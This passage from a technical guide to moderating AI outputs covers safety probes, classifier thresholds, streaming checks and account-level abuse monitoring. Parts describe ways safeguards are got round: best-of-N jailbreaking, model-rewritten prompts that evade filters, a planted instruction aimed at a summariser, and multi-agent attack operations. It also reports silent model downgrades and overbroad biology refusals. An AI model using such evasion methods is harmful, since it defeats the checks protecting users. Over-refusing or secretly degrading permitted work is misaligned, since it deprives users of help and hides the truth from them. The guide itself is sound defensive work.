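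Probes can also react to single words. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* gives the example of a probe for high-stakes situations that fired on a sentence about taking a food delivery through an emergency exit.

Access is a bigger obstacle for most operators. Only whoever runs the model can read its activations, so the example company, which uses a provider's model over the internet, cannot install a probe. An operator that runs an open model can, but the engineering is awkward because serving software processes many users' requests in one batch. *Undercurrent* (2026) explains that a team has to match each activation to the right request without slowing or crashing the service, and presents an open-source library for this.

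### Images and other languages

Microsoft grades images with the same four categories and levels as text. Context affects these grades too, so a rope is rated safe but a rope tied as a noose is rated low severity. OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner to check images and videos step by step as its models generate them. gpt-oss-safeguard reads only text, so an operator who uses it for a text service needs another detector when adding image generation.

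Detectors alone cannot identify some harmful images. A classifier can recognise nudity in a faked picture of someone's neighbour, but it cannot determine whether the picture shows a real person or whether that person consented. An operator can avoid having to determine this by blocking all realistic sexual images, including some legitimate ones, or it can rely on reports from victims.

A less visible gap is that filters may be less accurate in some languages than in others. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters in eight languages and warns that accuracy may vary in others. In the Qwen Team's comparison, an older open classifier called WildGuard has an F1 score of 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic on one set of harmful and harmless prompts. The largest Qwen3Guard, in strict mode, scores 92.1 and 88.4. For responses, WildGuard's drop is smaller but still serious, from 74.5 to 44.4,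 while Qwen3Guard's score barely changes.

A classifier may work poorly in a language that its underlying model handles well. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but on general knowledge questions, and says that this does not measure classification. The Qwen Team made most of its Chinese test sets by machine-translating existing ones, and the translated sets probably contain few of the insults that Chinese speakers use. If a tenth of the example service's users write in Polish, the operator needs Polish test examples written by Polish speakers.

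### Choosing the threshold

Every detector that returns a score needs a threshold, and the right one depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let *p* be the probability that a response is harmful, C_FP the cost of a wrong block (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a missed harm (a false negative). If the service blocks the response, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it shows the response, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

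*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Suppose the operator considers a missed harm 99 times as bad as a wrong block. The service should then block any response whose probability of being harmful is above 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%, which includes a response that is 98% likely to be harmless. This follows directly from the ratio, so an operator who finds it excessive should reconsider the 99. A missed instruction for suicide is far worse than a missed insult, so the ratio should differ between harms, and a single threshold for every category is hard to defend.

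The rule works only if *p* is calibrated, meaning that about 20% of responses with a score of 0.2 really are harmful. Raw scores are often not calibrated, probably most often because developers train on a much higher proportion of harmful examples than a live service sees. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a set in which half the examples are harmful, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a response from that set is harmful. In the example service, where the odds before any check are 1 to 999, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%, which is just short of the 1% threshold.

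Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds in a related way, by minimising a weighted sum of error rates. They gave the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. The first rate is a share of ordinary requests, and the second is a share of harmful ones, which are much rarer. Where 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, those weights therefore treat each missed harm as about 100 times as bad as a wrong flag, almost the same judgement as the 1% threshold.

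### Why most flags are wrong

The example service's classifier catches 950 of the day's 1,000 harmful responses. It also flags 4,995 (0.5%) of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 950 of its 5,945 flags are correct, a precision of 16%.

The classifier catches nearly all harmful responses and wrongly flags only a small share of harmless ones, but harmless responses are so common that most of its flags are false. On a test set that was half harmful, its precision would be 99.5%, so an operator should not expect a vendor's benchmark figure to hold on live traffic.

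With a miss 99 times as costly as a wrong block, it would still be better to block all 5,945 responses than none. But nearly 5,000 wrong blocks a day will annoy a lot of people, and a second checker can remove most of them. Suppose the operator sends only the flagged responses to a slower judge with a detection rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and blocks a response only if both checkers flag it. If their errors are independent, the result is:

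| | First checker alone | Both checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses caught | 950 | 931 |
| Harmful responses missed | 50 | 69 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 4,995 | about 250 |
| Precision | 16% | about 79% |

The judge reads only 0.6% of the traffic, so it can be expensive to run. Its false-positive rate is ten times that of the first checker. On all the traffic, that rate would produce about 50,000 wrong flags a day, which is far too many, but it causes few problems on 5,945 responses.

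Adding the second checker prevents about 4,745 wrong blocks a day but misses 19 more harms. This is worthwhile if a missed harm is less than about 250 times as bad as a wrong block, so the second checker helps an operator who puts the ratio at 99. The ratio might be much higher for encouragement to suicide, and if it exceeds 250, the operator would do better to act on the first flag alone.

### When the checkers make the same mistakes

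The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the judge's mistakes are independent of the first checker's. A joke that looks like a threat to one language model will often look like a threat to another, especially if both were trained on similar data. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 40% of the harmless responses that the first checker flagged, instead of 5%. About 2,000 wrong flags remain, and precision falls to about 32%. In the worst case, the judge repeats all 4,995 mistakes and precision returns to roughly 16%. The judge's false-positive rate over all traffic could still be 5%, so the problem would not show up in the vendor's figure.

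When an operator blocks a response only if both checkers flag it, shared misses do no extra harm, because the first checker has already let those responses through. If the judge's 20 misses per 1,000 harmful responses all fell among the 50 that the first checker missed, the pair would still catch 950. When the operator blocks a response if either checker flags it, correlated misses let more harmful responses through. The two checkers would together miss about 1 harmful response in 1,000 if their misses were independent, but 20 if the first checker also missed everything the judge missed.

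An operator can measure the more important effect fairly easily by having people label a sample of responses that the first checker flagged, then measuring the judge's error rates on that sample. It can also choose checkers of different kinds. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's score with a classifier's also worked better than averaging the two classifiers' scores, and used less computation.

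### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has developed the most thoroughly documented system of this kind. Its Constitutional Classifiers protect against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Staff write a "constitution" of forbidden and harmless topics, and language models use it to generate training examples for the classifiers. The harmless examples improve security as well as convenience. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), adding them improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because the classifiers learned the boundary between forbidden and harmless topics more precisely.

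The first version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers checked the user's request and the model's response separately. *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that it increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Participants in a public challenge found one universal jailbreak against it.

The 2026 successor classifies each response together with the request. "Yes, twice that amount would be enough" is harmless after a question about flour and dangerous after a question about an overdose, and a classifier given only the response cannot distinguish the two cases. Classifying the whole exchange takes more compute, so Cunningham and colleagues first run a lightweight linear probe on every exchange. The probe passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier. The final score is a weighted average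 of the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. The team trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd token would not trigger it.

The team compared four systems. A high-risk vulnerability here is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production queries refused |
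|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the third system, the small first classifier accounted for about 77% of the cost because it read everything. The probe removes nearly all of that cost.

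The evidence on robustness is weaker. At the third system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between one and two vulnerabilities, so finding one in the fourth system does not show that it is safer. The refusal rates also need careful interpretation. The authors contrast 0.05% with the 2025 system's 0.38%, but their version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%, and two of the alternatives refused less than the final system. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the system ran alongside live traffic. It counts all flagged queries, including those flagged wrongly, and does not measure how many harmful exchanges passed.

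### Probes at Google DeepMind and Reflection AI

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind did work that informed the probes now protecting Gemini in production, but they studied only users' requests, not the model's responses. In their two-stage design, a probe clears requests that score below a low threshold and flags those above a high one, and only the uncertain ones in between go to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap widely, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

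The selected probe and Flash each missed 8.6% of short requests for help with attacks. The probe missed 42% of requests that another model had rewritten to get past a filter, and Flash missed 21%. The probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short traffic, and Flash wrongly flagged 0.3%.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a newer probe that does cover responses. They trained it at Reflection AI on about a million passages from long sessions in which a model used tools. Each passage has its own label, whereas earlier teams usually gave one label to a whole turn or conversation. The probe can therefore learn that a refusal of a harmful request is not a harmful response. With both thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with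 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model used as a judge.

The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which had specialised training, while Kimi K3 had only a prompt and one attempt per passage. A language model also supplied the labels, and the team left out passages where its answers were inconsistent, which are likely to be the hardest. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and the language models flagged between 0% and 0.09%, though they read whole sessions at once. The language models also did better on isolated requests when the team allowed few false alarms. With a dedicated extra graphics processor, the probe reduced the model's output by only 0.6% at 64 simultaneous users.

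These systems look for help with weapons or hacking, so the operator's own checks would have to catch the message to the classmate. The example company could run a small Qwen3Guard model on every response and send the 5,945 responses flagged each day to gpt-oss-safeguard, along with the company's own policy on bullying. Both models are free to download and use commercially, so most of the cost would be for computing and for the labelled examples needed to test whether the two models make the same mistakes.

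## Deciding what happens to a flagged response

When the example service runs both checkers, it flags about 1,181 responses a day, and about 250 of them are harmless. The operator has to decide what each user gets, without knowing which flags are wrong. It has more choices than showing or blocking:

| Response | Fits when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | Any display does harm, as with a sexual image of a real person | The user may think the service is broken |
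| Fixed message | The operator wants wording it has approved in advance | The bully and the wrongly flagged user read the same words |
| Redact | The harm is in a removable detail, such as a home address | Useless when the harm is in the meaning |
| Regenerate | A sincere request got an unlucky answer | A determined user gets another try |
| Steer with added instructions | The request is suspicious but has harmless uses | The model may not follow the instructions |
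| Partial safe answer | General information is safe and working detail is not | Some detail can leak |
| Weaker model | The danger comes from what only a strong model can do | No help against insults |
| A person decides | The stakes are high and the user can wait | Slow and expensive |
| Crisis help | The user may be at risk | Can seem patronising if the flag is wrong |
| Release and log | The operator is testing a new filter | Harmful output reaches the user |

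Milder actions need less evidence. The service blocks a response when the probability of harm is above 1%. If failing to show a helpline to someone at risk is 990 times as bad as showing one needlessly, then by the formula behind that threshold, the service should show the helpline once the probability that the user is at risk reaches about 0.1%.

A helpline alone may not be enough. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's work with ThroughLine, an online crisis support organisation, on how models should respond to self-harm. The aim is for Claude to handle these conversations with some nuance rather than refuse to engage or misread the user's intent. The example service could likewise show the helpline beside a supportive reply.

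### Blocks, edits and second drafts

A fixed message shouldn't accuse the user. Some flags are wrong, and a harmful response may have followed an innocent question, so "I can't show that reply" is safer than "You have broken our rules". AWS also suggests putting a disclaimer before a doubtful response. That might suit uncertain medical information, but it would do little to help a student who is shown an insult.

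Regenerating works best when the model rarely produces the harmful output in that conversation. The diary conversation produced a similar insult in two of twenty reruns, so a second draft would be harmless about 90% of the time. If the output classifier caught 95% of the remaining insults, only about 1 second draft in 200 would still insult the student. That estimate is optimistic, because the classifier missed the original insult and could miss a similar one. Each new draft also gives a user who wants the insult another chance to get it, so the operator should allow only one and log both drafts.

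AWS says human review gives the greatest confidence and reserves it for the most critical responses. Reviewing 1,181 flagged responses a day at two minutes each would take about 39 hours, enough work for five full-time reviewers, and every user would have to wait. The operator could practically send little more than the credible threats to a person.

AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode", which evaluates content without blocking it. An operator can use it to test a new policy on live traffic and count the false positives before they affect users. The operator should set an end date for the test, because the new policy doesn't protect users in detect mode.

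### Steering the model and giving partial answers

If a classifier detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can change how Claude responds mid-conversation by automatically adding instructions to the system prompt. It gives no figures on how often these instructions work. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the response entirely. An operator can also guide responses through its own system prompt, for example by telling the model to help a student confront a classmate without insults.

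OpenAI changed the training instead. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) starts with a weakness in refusals. When asked how to ignite a firework mixture from a distance, o3 answered a neutrally worded request in full but refused a blunter request for the same information. GPT-5, trained with the new method, declined to give specifications even for the neutral version. It offered a checklist of questions for the supplier and a circuit template without numbers.

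The method teaches the model three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without working detail, and a refusal with an explanation and alternatives. The model then learns from scores. One grader rates safety, *s*, and another rates helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*.

A plainly dangerous answer has *s* = 0 and scores 0, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but scores low. In a hypothetical example, a safe general answer with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 scores 0.6, while a more detailed answer with *h* = 0.9 and a borderline *s* of 0.7 scores 0.63. The formula can therefore favor an answer that leaks a little harmful information if it is helpful enough.

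On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points when the user's intent was unclear and 10 points when it was malicious. Because those models differ in many other ways, the fairer comparison is between two smaller models that differ only in safety training. Outside reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the new method's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old method's. They found the new answers more helpful in 53% of pairs and the old ones more helpful in 30%. The gain in helpfulness is much clearer than the gain in safety.

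A more cautious variant, described in *ALTSTEER* (2026), keeps the refusal and steers the accompanying text towards an explanation and constructive alternatives. The example company can't retrain its provider's model, but it can discard a flagged draft and request a new one with instructions to respond this way.

### Handing the request to a weaker model

Some answers are dangerous only because a very capable model writes them. When a biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sends the request to Opus 5, which is less able to help a malicious user. Switching models would be pointless for the bullying message, since a much weaker model can also write a hurtful insult.

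According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks on Opus 5 and 5.5 cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that someone else wrote can trigger a switch to another model. Users see a notice, and each answer shows the name of the model that wrote it. Users can also turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation. If someone tries to extract the model's internal reasoning, the service blocks the request instead of switching models.

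Operators who use Claude through its API have to set up any fallback to a second model themselves. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, if a classifier stops a response halfway and there is no fallback model, the operator should discard the partial text. If there is a fallback model, it continues from the partial text when streaming is on, so the opening stays on the user's screen, and starts again when streaming is off. An operator worried about harmful openings might therefore prefer to turn streaming off for risky requests.

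### Checking text that the model hasn't finished

When a service streams its responses, the checker has to classify incomplete text. "Nobody in your year would notice if you" could end reassuringly, with "got one answer wrong", or cruelly, with "stopped turning up".

Suppose the example service's model writes 50 tokens a second, a response has 400 tokens and a check takes 100 milliseconds. The main options compare as follows:

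| Method | Time until the first words appear | Checks per response | What the user may see before a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the whole response first | 8.1 seconds | 1 | Nothing |
| Check 20-token pieces, about a sentence each | 0.5 seconds | 20 | Earlier pieces that passed |
| Check every token | 0.12 seconds | 400 | Earlier tokens that passed |
| Check in parallel and withdraw later | No added delay | Depends on the interval | About 50 tokens, if the result is one second late |

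The half-second delay is 0.4 seconds to fill a 20-token buffer plus 0.1 seconds for the check. If the model keeps generating during each check, the user waits only once, because each buffer takes longer to fill than to check. If the model stops for every check, the 20 checks add two seconds in total. Checking every token leaves 20 milliseconds per token, so a 100-millisecond checker would need to run five checks at once.

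The 50 tokens exposed in the parallel method are enough for two or three sentences. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes an asynchronous mode in which guardrails block the rest of the response once they find a problem. The operator's application then has to remove the text already on the screen, which the user may have read. AWS doesn't support masking sensitive information in this mode, so an operator who relies on redaction needs the buffered mode. For agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* sets a default interval of 50 characters between checks, often less than a sentence.

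For the example service, the half-second buffer looks like the best default. Few users would notice the delay, whereas with a parallel check the student could see the entire insult before the service withdraws it.

### Forecasting where a response is heading

Checkers that read every token usually look for the first point at which the text has become unsafe. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a checker called StreamGuard to forecast how harmful the completed response is likely to be. They cut responses off at many points and had four language models each write four continuations from every cut. An existing classifier scored the 16 completed texts, and StreamGuard learned to predict their average score from the opening alone. StreamGuard gives "To build a bomb, first you must" a high score before any instructions appear.

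The team compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream, the token-by-token version of the Qwen classifier, in strict mode. They used 813 unsafe responses and counted a flag as on time if it came by the end of the sentence where the harm began. The last row comes from a separate set of harmless responses that resemble unsafe ones:

| | StreamGuard, 8 billion parameters | Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion | Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4 billion |
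|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 92.6% | 89.9% | 91.0% |
| Late | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Missed | 4.9% | 7.9% | 6.3% |
| Harmless responses flagged | 4.5% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

The paper's headline comparison is between StreamGuard and the larger Qwen model, but the smaller Qwen model was better at catching harm, and StreamGuard's advantage over it is only about half as large. In 91% of the test responses, the harmful sentence was the first one, so the test provides little evidence about conversations that start harmless and become harmful later, where a forecast would be most useful.

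The checkers took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, well within the 20 milliseconds available. There is still a trade-off between acting early and avoiding wrong flags. When the team trained StreamGuard on the highest of the 16 scores instead of the average, it flagged 95.1% of unsafe responses on time, but also 6.8% of the harmless ones.

### Releasing one checked sentence at a time

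In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) check responses one sentence at a time, because single tokens carry too little meaning and whole responses arrive too late. Their system holds each sentence in a buffer until the checker passes it, while the model writes the next one. They trained the checker on 62,000 full and partial conversations, with extra examples from around the sentence where harm first appears.

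They tested it against five open classifiers and two general models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Across five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within their first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe responses at some point. One of those sets was the team's own, but SentGuard also outperformed Qwen3Guard-Stream on the other four, catching an average of 90.7% of unsafe responses within two sentences, compared with 77.8%. Their false-positive rates on those four sets were similar, at 8.1% for SentGuard and 8.5% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. SentGuard's 90.5% isn't comparable with StreamGuard's 92.6%, because Yu and colleagues count sentences from the start of the response, while Kavumba and colleagues measure from where the harm begins.

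In simulations with an average response of 160 tokens in 16 pieces, the buffer added 36 milliseconds to the time a response took to finish, at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second. This excludes the wait for the first piece, which would be about 0.2 seconds at the example service's speed. Stopping the model for every check added 576 milliseconds. A single check at the end also added 36 milliseconds, but its result came only after the model had finished.

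The false-positive rate is a bigger worry. At 7.41%, the example service would interrupt about 74,000 harmless responses a day, compared with 4,995 wrong flags from its current first checker. Ordinary traffic is easier to classify than these test sets, so the real number would probably be lower. But checking a response repeatedly also raises the risk of a wrong flag. A checker that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless pieces would interrupt 7.7% of harmless 16-piece responses if its errors were independent. An operator who moves a whole-response classifier to sentence-by-sentence checking should measure the per-response false-positive rate again.

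### Matching forbidden patterns exactly

A service that streams its responses in pieces can split a forbidden name across two of them. If one piece ends in "Kowal" and the next begins with "ski", a filter that reads each piece separately will miss "Kowalski". Rescanning the whole text after every piece catches the name, but the total work grows with the square of the text's length.

*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a matcher that saves its progress from one piece of a response to the next. Each rule has two patterns, such as a protected child's surname and the name of their school. When both have appeared, the matcher withholds the piece that completed the second. It also has to revise temporary matches, since "cat" at the end of one piece is no longer a whole word if the next piece begins with "s".

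Frost proves that this gives the same decision as a full rescan at every point, however the service divides the text. Tests on 101,653 cases with the production rules and 100,345 with a public rule set found no mismatches. On a text of 16,384 characters split into 64-character pieces, the matcher took 30.2 milliseconds and rescanning took 96.6. With 512-character pieces, rescanning was faster, taking 12.4 milliseconds to the matcher's 29.4.

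The guarantee covers only the written patterns. The production policy has four rules, and a paraphrase or a lookalike letter from another alphabet gets past them. Earlier pieces of text have also already been sent, so a reader might see "Kowal". Frost founded the company that makes the tested product, and nobody outside it has reproduced the results. For the example service, this would be a sensible backstop for a few court-protected names, behind a classifier that handles meaning.

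### When the checker doesn't answer

If a checker crashes or times out, the service must either release the response unchecked (failing open) or block it (failing closed). API7 documents a gateway that passes requests between applications and models and has a single setting for this choice. It recommends failing closed when strict enforcement matters more than availability.

Failing closed can be worse than failing open, even though it sounds safer. In a ten-minute outage, the example service would produce about 6,944 responses, of which about 7 would be harmful. Failing closed would block roughly 6,937 harmless responses to stop those 7. If letting a harmful response through is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, failing open is about a tenth as bad overall as failing closed.

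If someone can cause the check to fail, for instance with a request so long that the checker times out, the unchecked responses would be much more harmful than average. An operator could switch to a small local classifier during an outage, and fail closed for images and for conversations that already show signs of danger.

The log needs a separate value for "not checked", along with the reason and the time the checker took. If it records only blocks, an unchecked response looks the same as one that passed.

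### Failures that look normal in the logs

Anthropic returns a classifier's refusal as a successful request with the stop reason "refusal", whereas the gateway in Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* can return an error with the code GUARDRAIL_BLOCKED. Error counts therefore omit Anthropic's classifier refusals, which would mislead an operator who uses them to compare how often the two systems block responses.

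Handovers can also fail unnoticed. If the weaker model is overloaded, Anthropic's interface returns the original refusal. Anthropic advises operators to log every refusal and every answer from a fallback model, and to set an alert for a gap between the two counts. For about an hour after a handover, later messages may go straight to the weaker model without a new refusal, so the log should also record which model answered each message.

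Users may not be told why a response stopped. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* warns that the interface adds no explanation when a classifier stops a response, so an application that doesn't handle refusals shows a reply that breaks off. Operators can detect this by checking the log for refusals with no record of a message to the user, but only if they store what the application displayed as well as what the model returned.

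Providers have also deliberately hidden interventions from users. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic promised to tell users when it moved requests about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, by the software developer Simon Willison, points out that the system card (the provider's technical report on the model) also said Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, without notifying the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made these interventions visible. Before that change, an operator's log would presumably have shown an ordinary answer of lower quality, which is almost impossible to investigate.

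Wrongly refused questions are easier to find. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology handovers by about 85% in testing. The company says the classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but gives no detection rate. In security, Matt Suiche, who works at an AI security startup, complained that asking Fable to "write secure code" was enough to trigger a downgrade (The Context, 2026).

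Mistaken refusals tend to appear in the log as many refusals in one category, followed by users rewording harmless requests or sending complaints. The operator also needs to know whether a refusal came from a classifier or from the model itself. Anthropic uses the same stop reason for both, and a separate category field identifies the classifier. That field can be empty, so a person will need to read some cases. Complaints will undercount mistaken refusals, and deliberate testing before release gives a better estimate.

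The hardest failure to spot is a response that opens with an apology but still includes the dangerous detail, because a log that records only "refused" will count it as a success. Safe-completion training makes such leaks less serious but does not eliminate them. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, Yuan and colleagues rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The operator should therefore run the output check on refusals too, store the harm score with the refusal marker, and send refusals with high scores to a reviewer.

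## Finding and stopping abuse across conversations and accounts

The output check scores each response separately. If a user of the example service asks for one mildly unkind message about the same pupil every evening, none of the messages may reach the threshold, but thirty of them in a month can hurt more than a single vicious one. Someone has to look at the whole account to notice the pattern.

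Hacking can be spread across conversations in the same way. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A system administrator might ask either question, but the two together could be preparation for an attack.

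Repeated attempts can also get past a good filter. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone tries the same prompt hundreds of times with small changes until a version gets through. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past both the model's refusals and the output check. After 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The checks would still have stopped about 99% of the attempts, so a monthly summary would make them look very effective. The hundreds of failed attempts are the best evidence against the user, but only if someone counts them together.

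Attackers can also spread their work across several AI agents. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

### Counting flags by account

Abuse monitoring usually starts with the flags the classifiers already produce. The service groups them by account, scores the pattern, summarises the conversations behind it, looks for linked accounts and compares what it finds with outside information. A person then reviews the case and decides what to do.

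Simply counting each user's flags works badly if most flags are wrong. Suppose the example service sends its million daily responses to 100,000 users, ten each. A harmless user then receives 300 responses in 30 days. The first checker wrongly flags 0.5% of them, an average of 1.5 flags per user, so about 19% of harmless users would collect three or more by chance. If the service counts only the flags that both checkers raise, the average falls to 0.075, and about 7 in 100,000 harmless users would reach three.

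That calculation assumes that wrong flags are random. They will actually cluster on people such as crime writers, so the real number will be higher. Even so, the operator should count confirmed flags, because a rule based on the first checker alone would put about 19,000 innocent people under suspicion.

Microsoft's scoring system considers how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, whether the trend is getting worse and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts count as a sign of intent. Microsoft gives no formula, so an operator who wants a similar score has to write one.

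### A score that separates one bad night from a campaign

Suppose the example service gives each confirmed flag 1, 3 or 10 points for low, medium or high severity. It counts flagged requests as well as flagged responses, because a refused request is also evidence. The account's score is

score = Σ min(10, *P*) × 0.5^(*a*/14) + 5*R*.

The sum covers the days on which the account had a flag. *P* is the day's total points, capped at 10, and *a* is the number of days since then. Points lose half their weight every two weeks. *R* is the number of days in the past 30 on which the user targeted the same named person, not counting the first such day. The user gets a warning at a score of 8, and the account goes to a reviewer at 20.

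| Account | Flagged requests | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve medium requests about a former partner in one evening | 12 | 10 | Warning |
| Two medium requests about one pupil on each of five evenings, three days apart | 10 | 42.8 | Review |
| Seven medium requests a day about one pupil for two days | 14 | 24.5 | Review |
| One medium request about the same person every two weeks | 2 or 3 a month | At most 16 | Warning |

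A plain count would rank the angry user's bad night above the five-evening campaign. The daily cap prevents that, and the user's score drops to 5 after two weeks if they do nothing more. The third account matches the one the school reported earlier.

If each day starts at midnight, an angry hour on either side of it counts as two days of abuse and a repeated target, and the user goes to review with 24.5 points. The operator could start each day at 5 a.m. instead. The cap would also keep a single credible threat to someone's life from reaching review, so such a flag should go straight to a human reviewer, whatever the score.

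The patient user in the last row never reaches a reviewer. Halving the points every two months instead of every two weeks would help catch this user, but it would also keep mistaken flags on harmless accounts for longer. A novelist who works on the same bullying scene for five evenings scores 42.8, the same as the bully. Reviewers can use the score to decide which account to read first, but the service should not close an account because of its score alone.

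Even so, reviewing only the accounts that reach the review threshold saves a lot of reading. Reviewing all 1,181 flagged responses a day would take about 39 hours. If 30 accounts a day reach the threshold and each takes 15 minutes, the work takes 7.5 hours, which one reviewer can handle.

### Summaries of summaries

Some abuse doesn't trigger any flags. Someone might use one account to generate 400 posts praising a politician, each in the voice of a different voter. Each post is acceptable on its own, but together they are an influence operation.

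Anthropic looks for abuse across conversations with hierarchical summarization. A model briefly summarizes each interaction, and the system then analyses the summaries together for concerns about the account as a whole. Anthropic uses the method to monitor potentially harmful cyber activity and computer use, in which Claude operates a computer.

Summarizing each conversation makes a long account history quicker to read. An account with 200 conversations of 1,000 words each has 200,000 words. Summaries of 50 words each reduce that to 10,000 words, which a person could read in about 40 minutes and a model in seconds.

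This method's weak point is that the first summary can leave out important details. For example, "The user asked for help with a message to a classmate" is accurate but omits the pupil's name, which connects fourteen requests. An operator should instruct the summariser to keep the names of targets, any refusals and what the user did next. A user might also plant an instruction for the summariser to describe the conversation as homework, so a reviewer should read the original text before acting on a summary.

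### Linked accounts and outside intelligence

A user can spread requests across several accounts to avoid a ban, or open a new account after being banned. Services can look for accounts that share a payment card, device or phone number, or that ask about the same victim. These links can be misleading, since everyone at a school may share an IP address and a family may share a card. An operator should therefore investigate further before banning accounts that share only one detail.

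Anthropic also looks for abuse that its existing detection may have missed. Its threat intelligence staff compare signs of abuse, such as a sudden spike in activity, with an account's typical use. They check industry reports and open source repositories against internal data, and monitor social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums where abusers may operate.

A small operator cannot monitor hacker forums constantly, but it can occasionally search for its product's name together with "jailbreak". It can also record warnings from schools, victims and other companies in the system reviewers use to look up accounts.

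### What Microsoft, Amazon and Google keep and read

Providers run their own abuse monitoring, and their arrangements differ. Amazon's have changed the most. AWS previously described abuse detection on Bedrock, its platform for running other companies' models, as "fully automated", with no human review and no storage of inputs or outputs.

According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. AWS's *Data retention* explains that some model providers require this human review as a condition of access.

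The rule was even stricter in June 2026. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. AWS no longer shares this content with model providers.

Google Cloud logs prompts when its classifiers detect suspicious activity, and authorised employees may assess them. The three companies' published arrangements compare as follows:

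| | Microsoft (Azure OpenAI) | AWS (Bedrock) | Google Cloud (Vertex AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What monitoring stores | May store content for human review; automated review stores nothing | All traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1; flagged traffic to most OpenAI models | Suspicious prompts |
| How long | Its monitoring guide gives no period | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Whether staff read it | Yes, if automated review is unsure or unavailable | Flagged traffic to those two Claude models, and suspected child abuse images | Yes, flagged prompts |
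| What the customer hears | An email once Microsoft has confirmed abuse | An email may ask about the customer's use | Staff may ask for clarification |
| When access may end | Severe or recurring abuse, or failure to address it | Breach of the terms, or no reply | Severe or recurring abuse, or failure to address it |
| How to avoid human review | Get approval for modified monitoring | Use models that don't require it | Pay by invoice, or get an approved opt-out |

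Microsoft's reviewers use secured workstations, and a team manager has to approve each request for access. Reviewers for services deployed in the European Economic Area are also located there. Microsoft usually gives customers a chance to explain or fix the problem before suspending them.

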